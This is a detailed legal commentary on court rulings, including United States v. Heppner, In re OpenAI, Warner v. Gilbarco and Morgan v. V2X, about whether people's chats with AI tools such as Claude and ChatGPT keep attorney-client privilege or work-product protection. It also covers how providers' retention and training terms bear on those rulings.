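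*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026), an article published by the federal court bar association for the Northern District of New York, supports the ruling but loosely summarizes it as a finding that Heppner waived both privilege and work-product protection. Rakoff held that the documents were not work product in the first place, and he never considered whether Heppner had waived that protection. The difference matters to other litigants because work-product protection is harder to waive than privilege. A court that found a client's chats to be work product could agree with everything Rakoff wrote about Anthropic's policy and still protect them.

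### Work product in a criminal case

Rakoff relied on a 2003 Second Circuit decision that the work product doctrine protects materials prepared "by or at the behest of counsel" in anticipation of litigation. He was willing to assume that Heppner had anticipated litigation. But Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative, so he was not acting as his lawyers' agent. The lawyers had also conceded that the documents did not reflect their thinking, so disclosing the documents would not expose it.

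Heppner's lawyers cited *Shih v. Petal Card, Inc.*, a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in the same Manhattan court. The plaintiff had exchanged messages about her planned lawsuit with a man who was then her lawyer and later became her husband. The magistrate judge protected the messages whether or not he was acting as her lawyer at the time, and did not require an attorney to have directed the work. Rakoff respectfully disagreed, saying that *Shih* undermined the doctrine's purpose of protecting lawyers' thinking.

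Critics found this part of the ruling harder to accept than the part on privilege. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) called it surprising. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who runs the American Arbitration Association, and Shlomo Klapper, the founder of a company that builds AI for courts, attacked it in an April 2026 article in the *Sedona Conference Journal*. They pointed out that Rakoff had rejected *Shih* without acknowledging that it was a civil case governed by the broader wording of Rule 26(b)(3).

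Langan and colleagues reply that Rakoff had little choice, because a trial judge must follow the appeals court above him and the Second Circuit had used the "behest of counsel" formula for more than twenty years. This is a persuasive defense of the result, but less so of Rakoff's disagreement with *Shih*. He could have said that the civil rule did not apply to a criminal defendant and left *Shih* alone. By attacking its reasoning, he gave civil litigants in Manhattan something to cite against parties who use chatbots to prepare their own cases, even though the text of the civil rule favors those parties.

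Heppner's lawyers also invoked Rule 16(b)(2)(A) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which offers a similar protection. Under that rule, a defendant who must give documents to the prosecution in discovery may withhold reports or memoranda that he, his lawyer or his agent made while investigating or defending the case. Heppner's documents fit the words "made by the defendant", but Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because the FBI had seized them under an unchallenged warrant and the prosecutors had not requested them in discovery.

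Oddly, if the agents had missed the 31 documents and prosecutors had then requested them in discovery, Heppner would have had a good argument for refusing. Rakoff was following the wording of the rule, which limits only what a defendant must hand over. But the 2003 decision he took his standard from describes the work-product doctrine as "now codified" in that same part of Rule 16. If so, it is hard to see why the doctrine should exclude the defendant's own documents when the rule names them. The Second Circuit could resolve this, but Rakoff could not.

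### Whether a privacy policy can decide confidentiality

Most of the criticism concerns Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's privacy policy, because email and cloud-storage companies reserve similar rights. A March 2026 post on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog makes the comparison with Gmail and Google Docs. Curl and Kshirsagar make it with Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, and warn that Rakoff's reasoning could reach any document that a client prepares with cloud software or stores online. McCormack and Klapper make a similar argument, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (2026). No court accepts that clients lose privilege in every message they send through Outlook, but they would if a company's right to process and disclose data destroyed confidentiality.

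Langan and colleagues concede that the terms of ordinary cloud services also permit providers to access data and disclose it to the government, and that these terms have not destroyed confidentiality. This is a large concession, because Rakoff put most of his emphasis on the disclosure terms. It leaves training as the main difference between Claude and those services.

The case law is less one-sided than the critics suggest. They rely on *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*, in which New Jersey's highest court held that an employee kept her privilege in personal emails to her lawyer even though she had used a work computer and her employer had a monitoring policy. But the monitoring policy was the employer's, not the email provider's, and the California court in *Holmes* ruled against an employee who had used her employer's own system after a warning. Curl and Kshirsagar have a closer precedent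 in a 2024 Second Circuit decision, which held that Google's terms of service, which told users what the company might review, did not extinguish a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government.

The 2024 decision was about privacy from government searches, and privilege has its own test. Still, Heppner's opponent was also the government, and he too had clicked through a technology company's standard terms. Rakoff cited *United States v. Mejia* (2011) for the standard on confidentiality. In that case, a prisoner telephoned his sister on a line he knew the prison was recording. Heppner, at most, had agreed to a document in which Anthropic reserved a right to pass on his data in some circumstances, but Rakoff treated the two situations as equivalent without explaining why.

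#### Training as a kind of disclosure

Langan and colleagues argue that a provider that trains on chats might disclose them, because a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data. They cite experiments going back to 2021, when researchers got GPT-2 to repeat names, telephone numbers and email addresses. In January 2026 another team reported extracting substantial parts of copyrighted books from several commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Langan and colleagues note that McCormack and Klapper cited no authority for their claim that no human reads the text during training and that no identifiable version remains in retrievable form.

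The experiments show that the risk is real in general, but they are weak evidence about Heppner. Models reproduce text most readily when it is distinctive or repeated in their training data. Well-known books appear there in many copies, while a private chat would normally appear once. Langan and colleagues call the risk theoretical and allow that it might be small enough for a user to take reasonably. Lawyers already accept small risks when they use email, which a hacker or a careless employee of the provider could expose. Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 477R (2017), they should take reasonable precautions but need not eliminate the risk.

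Rakoff also left out facts that this argument needs. The law firm Cahill observed that he did not address Claude's option to opt out of training. Kemp faults him for relying on the broadest rights Anthropic had reserved without looking at Heppner's product tier or training preferences. Langan and colleagues infer that Heppner used the free version, and say neither the opinion nor the parties' briefs make clear whether he had turned on Claude's memory, which carries information from one conversation to another. Without these facts, nobody can tell whether Anthropic was ever entitled to train on the 31 exchanges.

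#### The argument that Claude is nobody

McCormack and Klapper mainly object that Rakoff treated Claude as a person in the conversation, or in their word an "interlocutor." Instead of asking whether a tool is a third party, they would have courts apply a test based on what the third-party rule is meant to guard against. A court would ask whether the recipient can testify, whether it can be subpoenaed as a legal person, and whether it can decide to reveal what it knows. None of these is true of Claude, so they conclude that using it discloses nothing.

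Langan and colleagues object that the article cites no authority for this list. They add that a system with memory might recall earlier inputs on demand, which is close enough to compelled testimony for a test presented as functional. A more basic problem is that Rakoff found disclosure to "Claude and Anthropic." Anthropic is a third party on all three counts, because its employees can testify, a court can order it to produce records, and it can hand them over voluntarily. The same is true of Google and Microsoft, whose customers keep their privilege. The test therefore fails to separate the cases whether a court applies it to the software or to the company, and judges still have to ask what the provider has agreed to do with the text.

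Curl and Kshirsagar make a fairer version of the complaint. They note that Rakoff described Claude as mere software when explaining why it could not have a privileged relationship with a user, as a third party when considering confidentiality, and as a possible lawyer's agent when considering what might have happened if counsel had directed the work. Rakoff could have avoided most of the inconsistency by distinguishing Claude from Anthropic, the company that runs it.

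McCormack and Klapper also propose that courts first ask whether the information was already privileged, and then whether putting it into the tool waived that privilege. As they put it, "Privilege in the inputs carries into the outputs." This approach would have helped Heppner only in part. It could have protected passages in which he gave Claude his lawyers' advice and Claude reworked it. It would not have protected a prompt in which he described the facts for the first time and asked what defenses he had, unless he could show that the prompt was a note for his lawyers.

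#### Who bears the cost

The critics also worry about clients with less money than Heppner. Curl and Kshirsagar cite rates of $50 to $150 an hour for legal interpreters and $300 to $500 an hour for forensic accountants. Clients who can pay such experts to help them communicate with a lawyer keep their privilege, while clients who use a cheap AI tool for the same job may lose it because of terms that few of them read and none can negotiate. Work-product protection will not help someone who wants to understand a contract or a tax question but does not anticipate a lawsuit.

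McCormack and Klapper raise a different imbalance. Prosecutors can use AI to prepare a case under their own protections, while a defendant who does the same creates a "timestamped, verbatim record" that prosecutors can read. This fairly describes what happened to Heppner, although he had a team from a large law firm and could have left the work to them.

These are good reasons for courts to be careful about confidentiality, but they do not show that a chat without a lawyer should be privileged. Curl and Kshirsagar accept this. They compare Heppner to a man who tells a knowledgeable friend about his legal trouble, or who researches securities-fraud defenses on Google and hands his lawyer the printout. They also compare him to a client whose legal pad the FBI seizes before he has shown it to his lawyer. This last example makes Heppner's position look weaker than it was, because he had shared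 the contents of his chats with his lawyers, and under *DeFonte* that could have made handwritten notes privileged.

Curl and Kshirsagar would have courts decide confidentiality from the facts of each case. A judge would consider whether the client prepared the material for counsel, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it secret. This approach is better than Rakoff's, but courts should still treat the privacy policy as evidence. One reasonable step is to choose a service that does not train on what its users type, and a court can check that only by reading the terms and the settings. On the record Rakoff described, the policy was not enough to show that Heppner had given up confidentiality, though the ruling on most of the documents would have been the same without it.

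### What Rakoff left undecided

Washington Legal Foundation (2026) stresses that Rakoff did not hold that using generative AI always waives protection. He did not need to rule on a lawyer's own use of AI, a system closed to the public, or a provider with a stricter privacy policy. Morrison Foerster's *Privilege in the Age of AI* likewise ties the outcome to the public tool and its terms, the lack of direction from counsel, and the absence of counsel's thinking from the documents.

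Lawyers have paid most attention to Rakoff's remark about *Kovel* and AI use directed by counsel. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats *Kovel* as perhaps the best available way to protect such work and says the attorney must direct every step and document the direction. Keeping a record is sensible, but Rakoff mentioned only a lawyer who directs the client to use Claude, which is much less than directing every step.

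Rakoff did not explain how a lawyer's direction would solve the problem he had found with Anthropic's policy, which gives the company the same rights over a consumer's chats whether or not a lawyer suggested them. Either the policy matters less than he suggested or the lawyer has to direct the client to a service with better terms, and a cautious lawyer will assume the latter.

### The verdict and the ruling's influence

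After a three-week trial, a jury convicted Heppner in May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors. The prosecutors' announcement of the verdict describes a fabricated $141 million debt, backdated documents and falsified board minutes. It does not mention Claude, so it gives no sign that the 31 documents contributed to the conviction.

Rakoff postponed Heppner's October 21, 2026 sentencing without setting a new date, as Kelly (2026) reported in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. Heppner had just replaced his lawyers after a complete breakdown in communications, according to court records, and he reportedly plans to appeal. A defendant ordinarily cannot appeal a conviction until he is sentenced, so as of late October the Second Circuit had not had a chance to review the privilege ruling. It may never do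 so, because Heppner would have to raise the issue and the judges could decline to decide it if they thought the documents had not affected the verdict.

In June 2026, Langan and colleagues knew of no other federal court that had ruled on a represented defendant's use of AI without a lawyer's direction, but they counted two that had protected the AI work of people suing without a lawyer. Most of the difference between the early decisions comes from their facts and from the civil work-product rule, although the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* presents them as a conflict. *Heppner* binds no other judge, and Rakoff's colleagues in Manhattan are free to disagree with it, as he did with *Shih*.

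## In re OpenAI: chat records held by the provider

When Judge Rakoff found that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, he cited a January 5, 2026 order from a copyright case in the same Manhattan court. In that order, Judge Sidney Stein required OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organizations and authors. The users were not parties to the case, and Stein did not decide whether any conversation was privileged.

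A provider's records matter to privilege because confidentiality depends partly on who else can obtain a communication. The woman in the contract dispute can delete a chat from her account, but a court can order the company to keep its copy or hand it over. Her opponent can argue that nobody who accepts this risk expects secrecy, but on its own that argument is too broad, because it would also remove privilege from email.

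### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The news organizations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted, and the company cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws" as obstacles.

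By May, OpenAI had still not told Judge Wang whether it would set the chats aside voluntarily. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further order. The order covered even chats that a user had asked OpenAI to delete or that a privacy law required it to delete.

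The order did not cover every customer. The table is based on the account by OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. The API in the last two rows is the service businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| OpenAI product | Covered by the order? | OpenAI's normal practice in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it |
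| ChatGPT Team | Yes | The same, with each user controlling retention |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | The same, with the organization's administrators controlling retention |
| API, standard terms | Yes | Removes prompts and outputs from its logs after 30 days |
| API, zero data retention | No | Never stores prompts or outputs |

A small law firm paying for the Team plan, a business product, was in the same position as anyone with a free account. Customers with zero retention had the most reliable exemption, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Enterprise customers were exempt because Judge Wang said so at a hearing on May 27, and another judge could decide differently.

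OpenAI asked Stein to overturn the order, and he refused on June 26. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). A ChatGPT user named Hunt tried to join the case to defend users' privacy. Wang turned him down, mainly because she considered users' constitutional and contractual rights a side issue in a copyright dispute, according to the Ars Technica report *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. Her refusal left OpenAI to argue for users' privacy. A provider is poorly placed to argue for their privilege, because it does not know which chats repeat a lawyer's advice.

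The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed to by both sides, ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news organizations had identified. In an October update, Lightcap said that the stored data dated from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that OpenAI was not giving it to anyone "at this time." A client who deleted a chat that summer may therefore have believed it was gone while OpenAI was keeping it under a court order she did not know about.

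### The demand for 20 million conversations

The 20 million conversations came from a different dataset, the consumer chats that OpenAI had retained in the ordinary way. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion. OpenAI spent more than two months removing identifying details from the smaller sample, then proposed to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

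On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why two safeguards were inadequate: the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order, which limited what the parties could do with confidential material from discovery. She also cited a California case in which a magistrate judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had been willing to produce those records, so Anthropic's decision should not bind other companies' users.

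After Wang declined to reconsider, OpenAI took the dispute to Stein. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on December 10, raised the privacy objections of users outside the case and challenged a further order giving the same logs to the authors. Stein rejected the objections on January 5, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents," as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

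Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations that never mentioned a plaintiff's article could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defense because they might show, for example, whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the news. Stein also held that Wang had no duty to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. On privacy, he relied on the protective order, the removal of identifying details and the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million.

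OpenAI had cited a securities case about wiretapped telephone calls. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Stein called ChatGPT users' privacy interests "sincere" but distinguished their chats from the wiretapped calls because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

OpenAI has since complied, giving the plaintiffs access under controls meant to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant material. On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations, which it had only recently discovered (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). These conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). As of January,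 the news organizations were also pursuing the deleted chats (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*).

### What the orders decided about users

Wang decided that the logs were relevant and that the safeguards protected users' privacy well enough, and Stein upheld that ruling. A district judge may set aside a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance himself.

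Rakoff read more into the order than it can support. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he cited it to show that AI users "do not have substantial privacy interests" in what they voluntarily disclose to the platform. But Stein had approved disclosure of a reduced sample, with names removed, to litigants who had no interest in the individual users. The prosecutors in *Heppner* wanted a named defendant's account of his own defense, so none of Stein's safeguards would have protected him.

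In discovery, a judge can weigh a privacy interest against the other side's need for evidence, and often orders disclosure, but attorney-client privilege can't be overridden merely because the evidence would be useful. If the sample included a privileged conversation, the user had a stronger objection than any Stein considered, but no practical way to learn that the conversation was included.

She probably did not lose the privilege when OpenAI produced the conversation, because a court compelled the company to do so over its objection. If she waived anything, she did so earlier by typing the advice into ChatGPT. The practical danger is also small, because the sample contains about one in a thousand conversations or fewer, and the recipients are looking for copied articles. But the legal advice remains after names are removed, and someone who knew the dispute might recognize it from the facts.

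### What providers' terms allow

The handling of chat records differs more between consumer and business accounts than between the main providers. In August 2026, The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices. Both companies usually remove deleted chats within 30 days, offer consumers a temporary or "incognito" mode, and comply with valid subpoenas. OpenAI may keep even temporary chats if it has banned the account or the law requires it.

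Both companies may also contact the authorities without being asked. OpenAI does so when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others," after software flags a conversation and staff review it. Anthropic may disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Anthropic's wording is broader because it includes property and does not require the danger to be imminent. Neither exception is likely to matter to someone asking about a contract, but because staff review some conversations, her opponent could argue that she should have expected someone else to read hers.

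Google was more explicit about human readers in its 2025 privacy notice for consumer Gemini, warning users not to enter confidential information because reviewers read some chats. It could keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if users deleted their history. Microsoft's consumer Copilot stored conversations for 18 months by default in 2025 and let users opt out of training. Both companies promised not to train their general models on customers' content from their business products, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 Copilot, without permission.

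The Post reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises and offer some enterprise customers zero retention, which consumers cannot get. A client who wants zero retention must therefore use an account that her lawyer or employer controls, and her employer's administrators may be able to read what she types.

### How chat histories reach court

Most of the chat histories known to have reached court got there in ways that did not depend on the provider's terms. The Post's review of public records and local news found a dozen court cases in two years in which someone cited chatbot transcripts, which is surely an undercount because much evidence never becomes public. In many of the cases, the police or an opposing party found the transcripts on the user's own device. In a handful, an AI company reported the conversation.

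TechSpot, summarizing the review, describes Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student accused of damaging 17 cars. Schaefer let officers search his phone, so they did not need a warrant. They found that he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me." He pleaded guilty. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people agree to such searches.

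Opponents in civil lawsuits have obtained people's chats through discovery. A tire salesman in Michigan, whose former employer accused him of taking its customers, had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could recover deleted emails, including by subpoena. The employer argued that this showed he had tried to hide evidence, and the judge ordered the salesman to pay some of the employer's legal fees. In a lawsuit over social media addiction, the defendants obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager identified as R.K.C. He had asked the chatbot what his father meant by saying he would get a million-dollar settlement. If the father was passing on an estimate from their lawyer, the question could have revealed legal advice.

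Providers are a less common source of chat records, at least for now. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025. That was over four times the figure for the same period a year earlier, but tiny for a company that reports more than a billion weekly users.

### Claiming privilege before anyone reads the chats

A client has the best chance of protecting a chat in civil discovery, because the demand comes to her. Her lawyer can read the history first, withhold what is privileged and list it for the other side, and a judge can settle any dispute before the opponent sees the text. This works only if she tells her lawyer the chats exist. If she deletes them once she expects a lawsuit, a court may penalize her under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers the loss of electronic evidence a party should have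 kept.

With a search warrant, the government gets the device before anyone can object, although Heppner's lawyers got the prosecutors to wait for a ruling before reading the documents. If a suspect hands over an unlocked phone, the officer may read the chats on the spot, and prosecutors can later argue that the suspect waived any privilege by consenting.

When investigators seek chat records from the provider, the client's ability to object depends on whether she learns of the request in time. OpenAI usually notifies users, but a court can forbid it. In June 2026, Kim, a criminal defendant in Manhattan, found out in time, and his lawyer asked the judge to quash a government subpoena to OpenAI. The lawyer argued that the results would reveal work product and "the substance of privileged communications" between him and Kim, according to Inner City Press (2026). Kim's objection differs from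 most of Heppner's claim because it concerns chats about what his lawyer had already told him. If the judge accepts that description, the dispute is about waiver, and the government cannot win merely by showing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer.

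## Warner v. Gilbarco and Morgan v. V2X: people representing themselves

On February 10, 2026, the day Judge Rakoff ruled against Heppner, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to let an employer see how its opponent, Sohyon Warner, had used ChatGPT. Warner was a pro se litigant, meaning she represented herself. A pro se litigant who asks a chatbot about her case can't claim attorney-client privilege for the exchange because she has no attorney, so she has to rely on work-product protection. Seven weeks later, in Morgan v. V2X, a magistrate judge in Colorado agreed with the Warner ruling and gave fuller reasons, though neither ruling binds any other court.

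### What Warner's employer demanded

Warner was in an employment dispute with Gilbarco, and her lawyers had withdrawn. On December 23, 2025, 18 days after the discovery deadline, Gilbarco asked the court to order her to produce "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the lawsuit. It also wanted an itemized list of anything the judge allowed her to withhold as protected. Gilbarco's lawyers had already asked her about AI at her deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, and the judge thought they had spent an "inordinate" amount of time on the subject.

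In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) denied Gilbarco's request because it came too late. He discussed AI only in the alternative reasons he gave in case that one was wrong. Gilbarco would have lost on timing alone, so a later judge who disagrees with what he wrote about AI can give it less weight.

The first alternative ground was that Warner's use of AI was irrelevant to the dispute, or so marginally relevant that the demand was disproportionate. Patti wrote that "Defendants' preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate." Evidence that she had uploaded Gilbarco's confidential documents to an AI service would have been a better reason for asking, but Patti had already confirmed that Gilbarco had none.

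Patti also held that the material was work product under Rule 26(b)(3). He had ruled in 2019 that a pro se litigant can claim that protection. Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived it by using ChatGPT. Patti disagreed, holding that a litigant loses this protection only if she gives the material to her opponent or shares it in a way that will probably let the opponent get it. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons," even if they have "administrators somewhere in the background."

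The best-known sentence in the order is one that Patti quoted with approval from Warner's brief. Warner had written that Gilbarco's theory would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment," and that no court had endorsed such a result. Gilbarco had cited no case for its theory, only a legal news article that contained rhetorical questions. Warner's statement about the courts remained accurate after *Heppner*, because Rakoff never found that anyone had waived work-product protection.

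Her argument is a good answer to the claim that any processing by an outside company waives protection, since a rule that broad would expose most of what people write. But a court could adopt a narrower rule in which waiver depends on whether the provider may use the text for its own purposes, and most ordinary drafting would stay protected. Patti did not discuss OpenAI's terms or say what kind of account Warner had.

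In the same order, the judge refused Warner's demand for two reports of Gilbarco's internal investigations. He observed that each side wanted the other's thinking while hiding its own, and he refused both requests. He read the reports privately before protecting them, but he protected Warner's AI use as a category, without looking at individual chats.

### How Morgan read the work-product rule

Archie Morgan, a manager, sued V2X without a lawyer, claiming that the company had dismissed him because of his race and national origin and in retaliation for his complaints. V2X said it had dismissed him for legitimate reasons after an investigation with more than 30 witnesses. Both sides appeared to be using AI. V2X wanted Morgan to name the AI tool he used and the protective order to cover AI expressly.

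In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) read the wording of Rule 26(b)(3) as covering parties who have not yet hired a lawyer and those who never do. She found support in the history of the rule's 1970 amendment. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court above her, had not decided whether pro se litigants can use the rule, but trial courts elsewhere had protected these litigants' diaries, notebooks and notes.

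Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that the rule's extra protection for mental impressions does not cover those of a party, but she thought they still get the ordinary protection. An opponent who shows substantial need could therefore reach a pro se litigant's thinking more easily than a lawyer's. Patti seems to have been more generous, since he quoted Warner's complaint that Gilbarco was disregarding the "heightened protection" for opinion work product. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reads his order as granting that protection. Dominguez Braswell reads the text better, even if the result is hard on people who have to represent themselves.

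She also thought it fair to give pro se litigants the same protections as lawyers, since courts hold them to the same standards. She called AI one of the most powerful knowledge tools ever to reach the public and suggested that it might, for the first time, let people act as both party and advocate.

### Why storage by the provider did not waive protection

Dominguez Braswell accepted that widely available systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect what users type, for training and other purposes. She gave two reasons why this did not automatically destroy Morgan's protection.

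One was about privacy. Nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and she asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. She relied on *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with their provider, and on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court reasoned similarly about phone companies' location records. She acknowledged that both cases concern government searches but thought the principle carried over.

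She added that the case for privacy is arguably stronger with AI than with email, because chatbots "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to confide in them. This part is less convincing. The research she cited found that people often tell chatbots sensitive things without appreciating what happens to the information. That shows users trust chatbots, but a court deciding whether an expectation of privacy is reasonable needs to know whether that trust is justified.

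Dominguez Braswell did not need the privacy argument, because her other reason was enough. Under the version of the test she used, waiver of work product depends on whether a disclosure substantially increased an adversary's chance of getting the material. She wrote that using AI "technically" discloses information to a third party, but that the information is highly unlikely to reach an adversary "absent some legal process to compel it."

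In this motion, V2X wanted the name of a tool and a new clause in the protective order, and it got both. It had not asked for Morgan's prompts or outputs, so what the judge wrote about waiver, like Patti's remarks, was not necessary to the result.

### Why Morgan still had to name his tool

Morgan argued that his choice of software revealed his strategy. Dominguez Braswell did not rule out such a claim. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), another appeals court had protected a lawyer's selection of a few documents from thousands, and some courts have extended the doctrine to a party's methods as well as its papers. But Morgan had the burden of proof and offered only a general assertion. It is hard to see what he could have added, since a person's choice of Claude over Gemini reveals almost nothing about his case.

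V2X had a legitimate reason to ask which AI system Morgan had used. He appeared to have put the company's confidential information into one already, and V2X needed to identify it to judge the damage. Dominguez Braswell gave him ten days to name every AI platform he had used with that material, but he did not have to list tools he had used only for other work.

### The three contract terms

Each side had proposed its own AI clause. Morgan's would have required a "secure, closed-circuit environment" and excluded providers whose terms allowed training or internal human review. Dominguez Braswell thought this dealt mainly with unauthorized access and only vaguely with what AI companies do with the data themselves. V2X's version looked to her as if the company had written it around its own contracts with AI providers. She wrote a third, which applies to both sides. Nobody may put confidential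 information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract does the following:

- It prohibits the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model.
- It prohibits the provider from disclosing inputs to any third party, except where that is essential to delivering the service. Any such third party must accept obligations at least as protective as the court's order.
- It lets the user remove or delete all the confidential information on request.

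A party who relies on such a contract must keep written documentation of these protections.

The first term probably does not forbid all storage. The words "to train or improve its model" seem to limit both storing and using, so a provider that keeps text for 30 days to detect misuse could still comply. The third term also suggests this, because a right to delete would have little purpose if the provider could never store anything. The second term is stricter than it may look because it makes no exception for legal process, although no contract can free a provider from a valid court order.

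Turning off training in a consumer account would still not satisfy the clause, because consumer agreements usually reserve wider rights to disclose data than the second term allows. Dominguez Braswell told Morgan in a plain-language summary that he could not put confidential information into standard ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. She admitted that her clause would exclude most free and cheap tools, and that a pro se litigant might be unable to buy or afford an enterprise account. To limit the harm, she cautioned both sides against marking too much material confidential. Morgan could still use ordinary AI tools for work that did not involve uploading confidential material.

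The same judge was relaxed about Morgan's notes and strict about V2X's documents, even though both would go to the same AI company, because the tests are different. Work-product protection guards against disclosure to an adversary, while the protective order forbade disclosure to anyone not on its list. Uploading both to ChatGPT could therefore leave Morgan's own analysis protected but put him in breach of the order.

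### Later rulings on pro se litigants

The federal court in New Mexico followed *Morgan* on April 22, 2026, in *Tym v. Cerno*. The defendants wanted the prompts that a pro se plaintiff had given to AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to Charlotin, who keeps a database of rulings on AI use and discovery, the court held that talking to an AI system does not automatically forfeit work-product protection. The protection might apply if the plaintiff had used one to prepare filings or get ready for hearings.

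In June, a New York state trial court considered a more direct attempt to obtain a pro se litigant's AI records. The plaintiffs in a dispute over a lending business had subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs that John Recchio, a pro se defendant, had used to draft his court papers, and for any that mentioned the plaintiffs, the business or the claims. In *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena.

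In *Assini*, unlike in *Warner* or *Morgan*, the protection of AI material was necessary to the result, because the plaintiffs wanted the chats themselves and lost on this ground. But the reasoning is thin. New York protects material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation," and the person claiming the protection has to prove it. Fischer did not explain how Recchio had done so for every prompt that mentioned the business. She also quoted *Morgan*'s weaker argument, about privacy, and left out the passage on adversaries. She warned Recchio that he could face sanctions if he ignored the state's new rules on AI in court papers.

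Littiece Jones, another pro se plaintiff, claimed the wrong protection, attorney-client privilege. She was suing Delta Air Lines for employment discrimination in the same Michigan federal court as Warner. At her deposition in January 2026, she admitted having ChatGPT open but, Charlotin reports, cited the privilege when she refused to say whether she was typing into it. Judge Susan DeClercq held an emergency conference and barred her from using AI to answer questions. eDiscovery Today's *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that Jones could not claim the privilege "because there [was] no attorney present." DeClercq dismissed the case in April because Jones had repeatedly failed to provide evidence, not because she had used ChatGPT.

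*Jones v. Delta Air Lines* does not contradict *Warner*. *Deponent's Use of A.I. to Answer Deposition Questions Barred* (Berman, 2026) describes the holding as being about attorney-client privilege, which Warner did not need. Work-product protection would not have entitled Jones to keep using ChatGPT during the deposition either. A deposition is meant to find out what the witness knows, and DeClercq also barred her from getting help from any other person. If Jones had used ChatGPT the night before to prepare, *Warner* would support keeping those chats from Delta.

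### How far the rulings conflict with Heppner

Commentators disagree about whether these cases are consistent with *Heppner*. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* says the *Heppner* and *Warner* rulings applied existing law to different facts. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* says they answered different questions, since Rakoff considered whether protection existed at all and Patti considered what the civil rules let an employer demand. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Work Product Privilege and AI* (2026) doubts that the two rulings can be reconciled, given their language, even though only one litigant was pro se.

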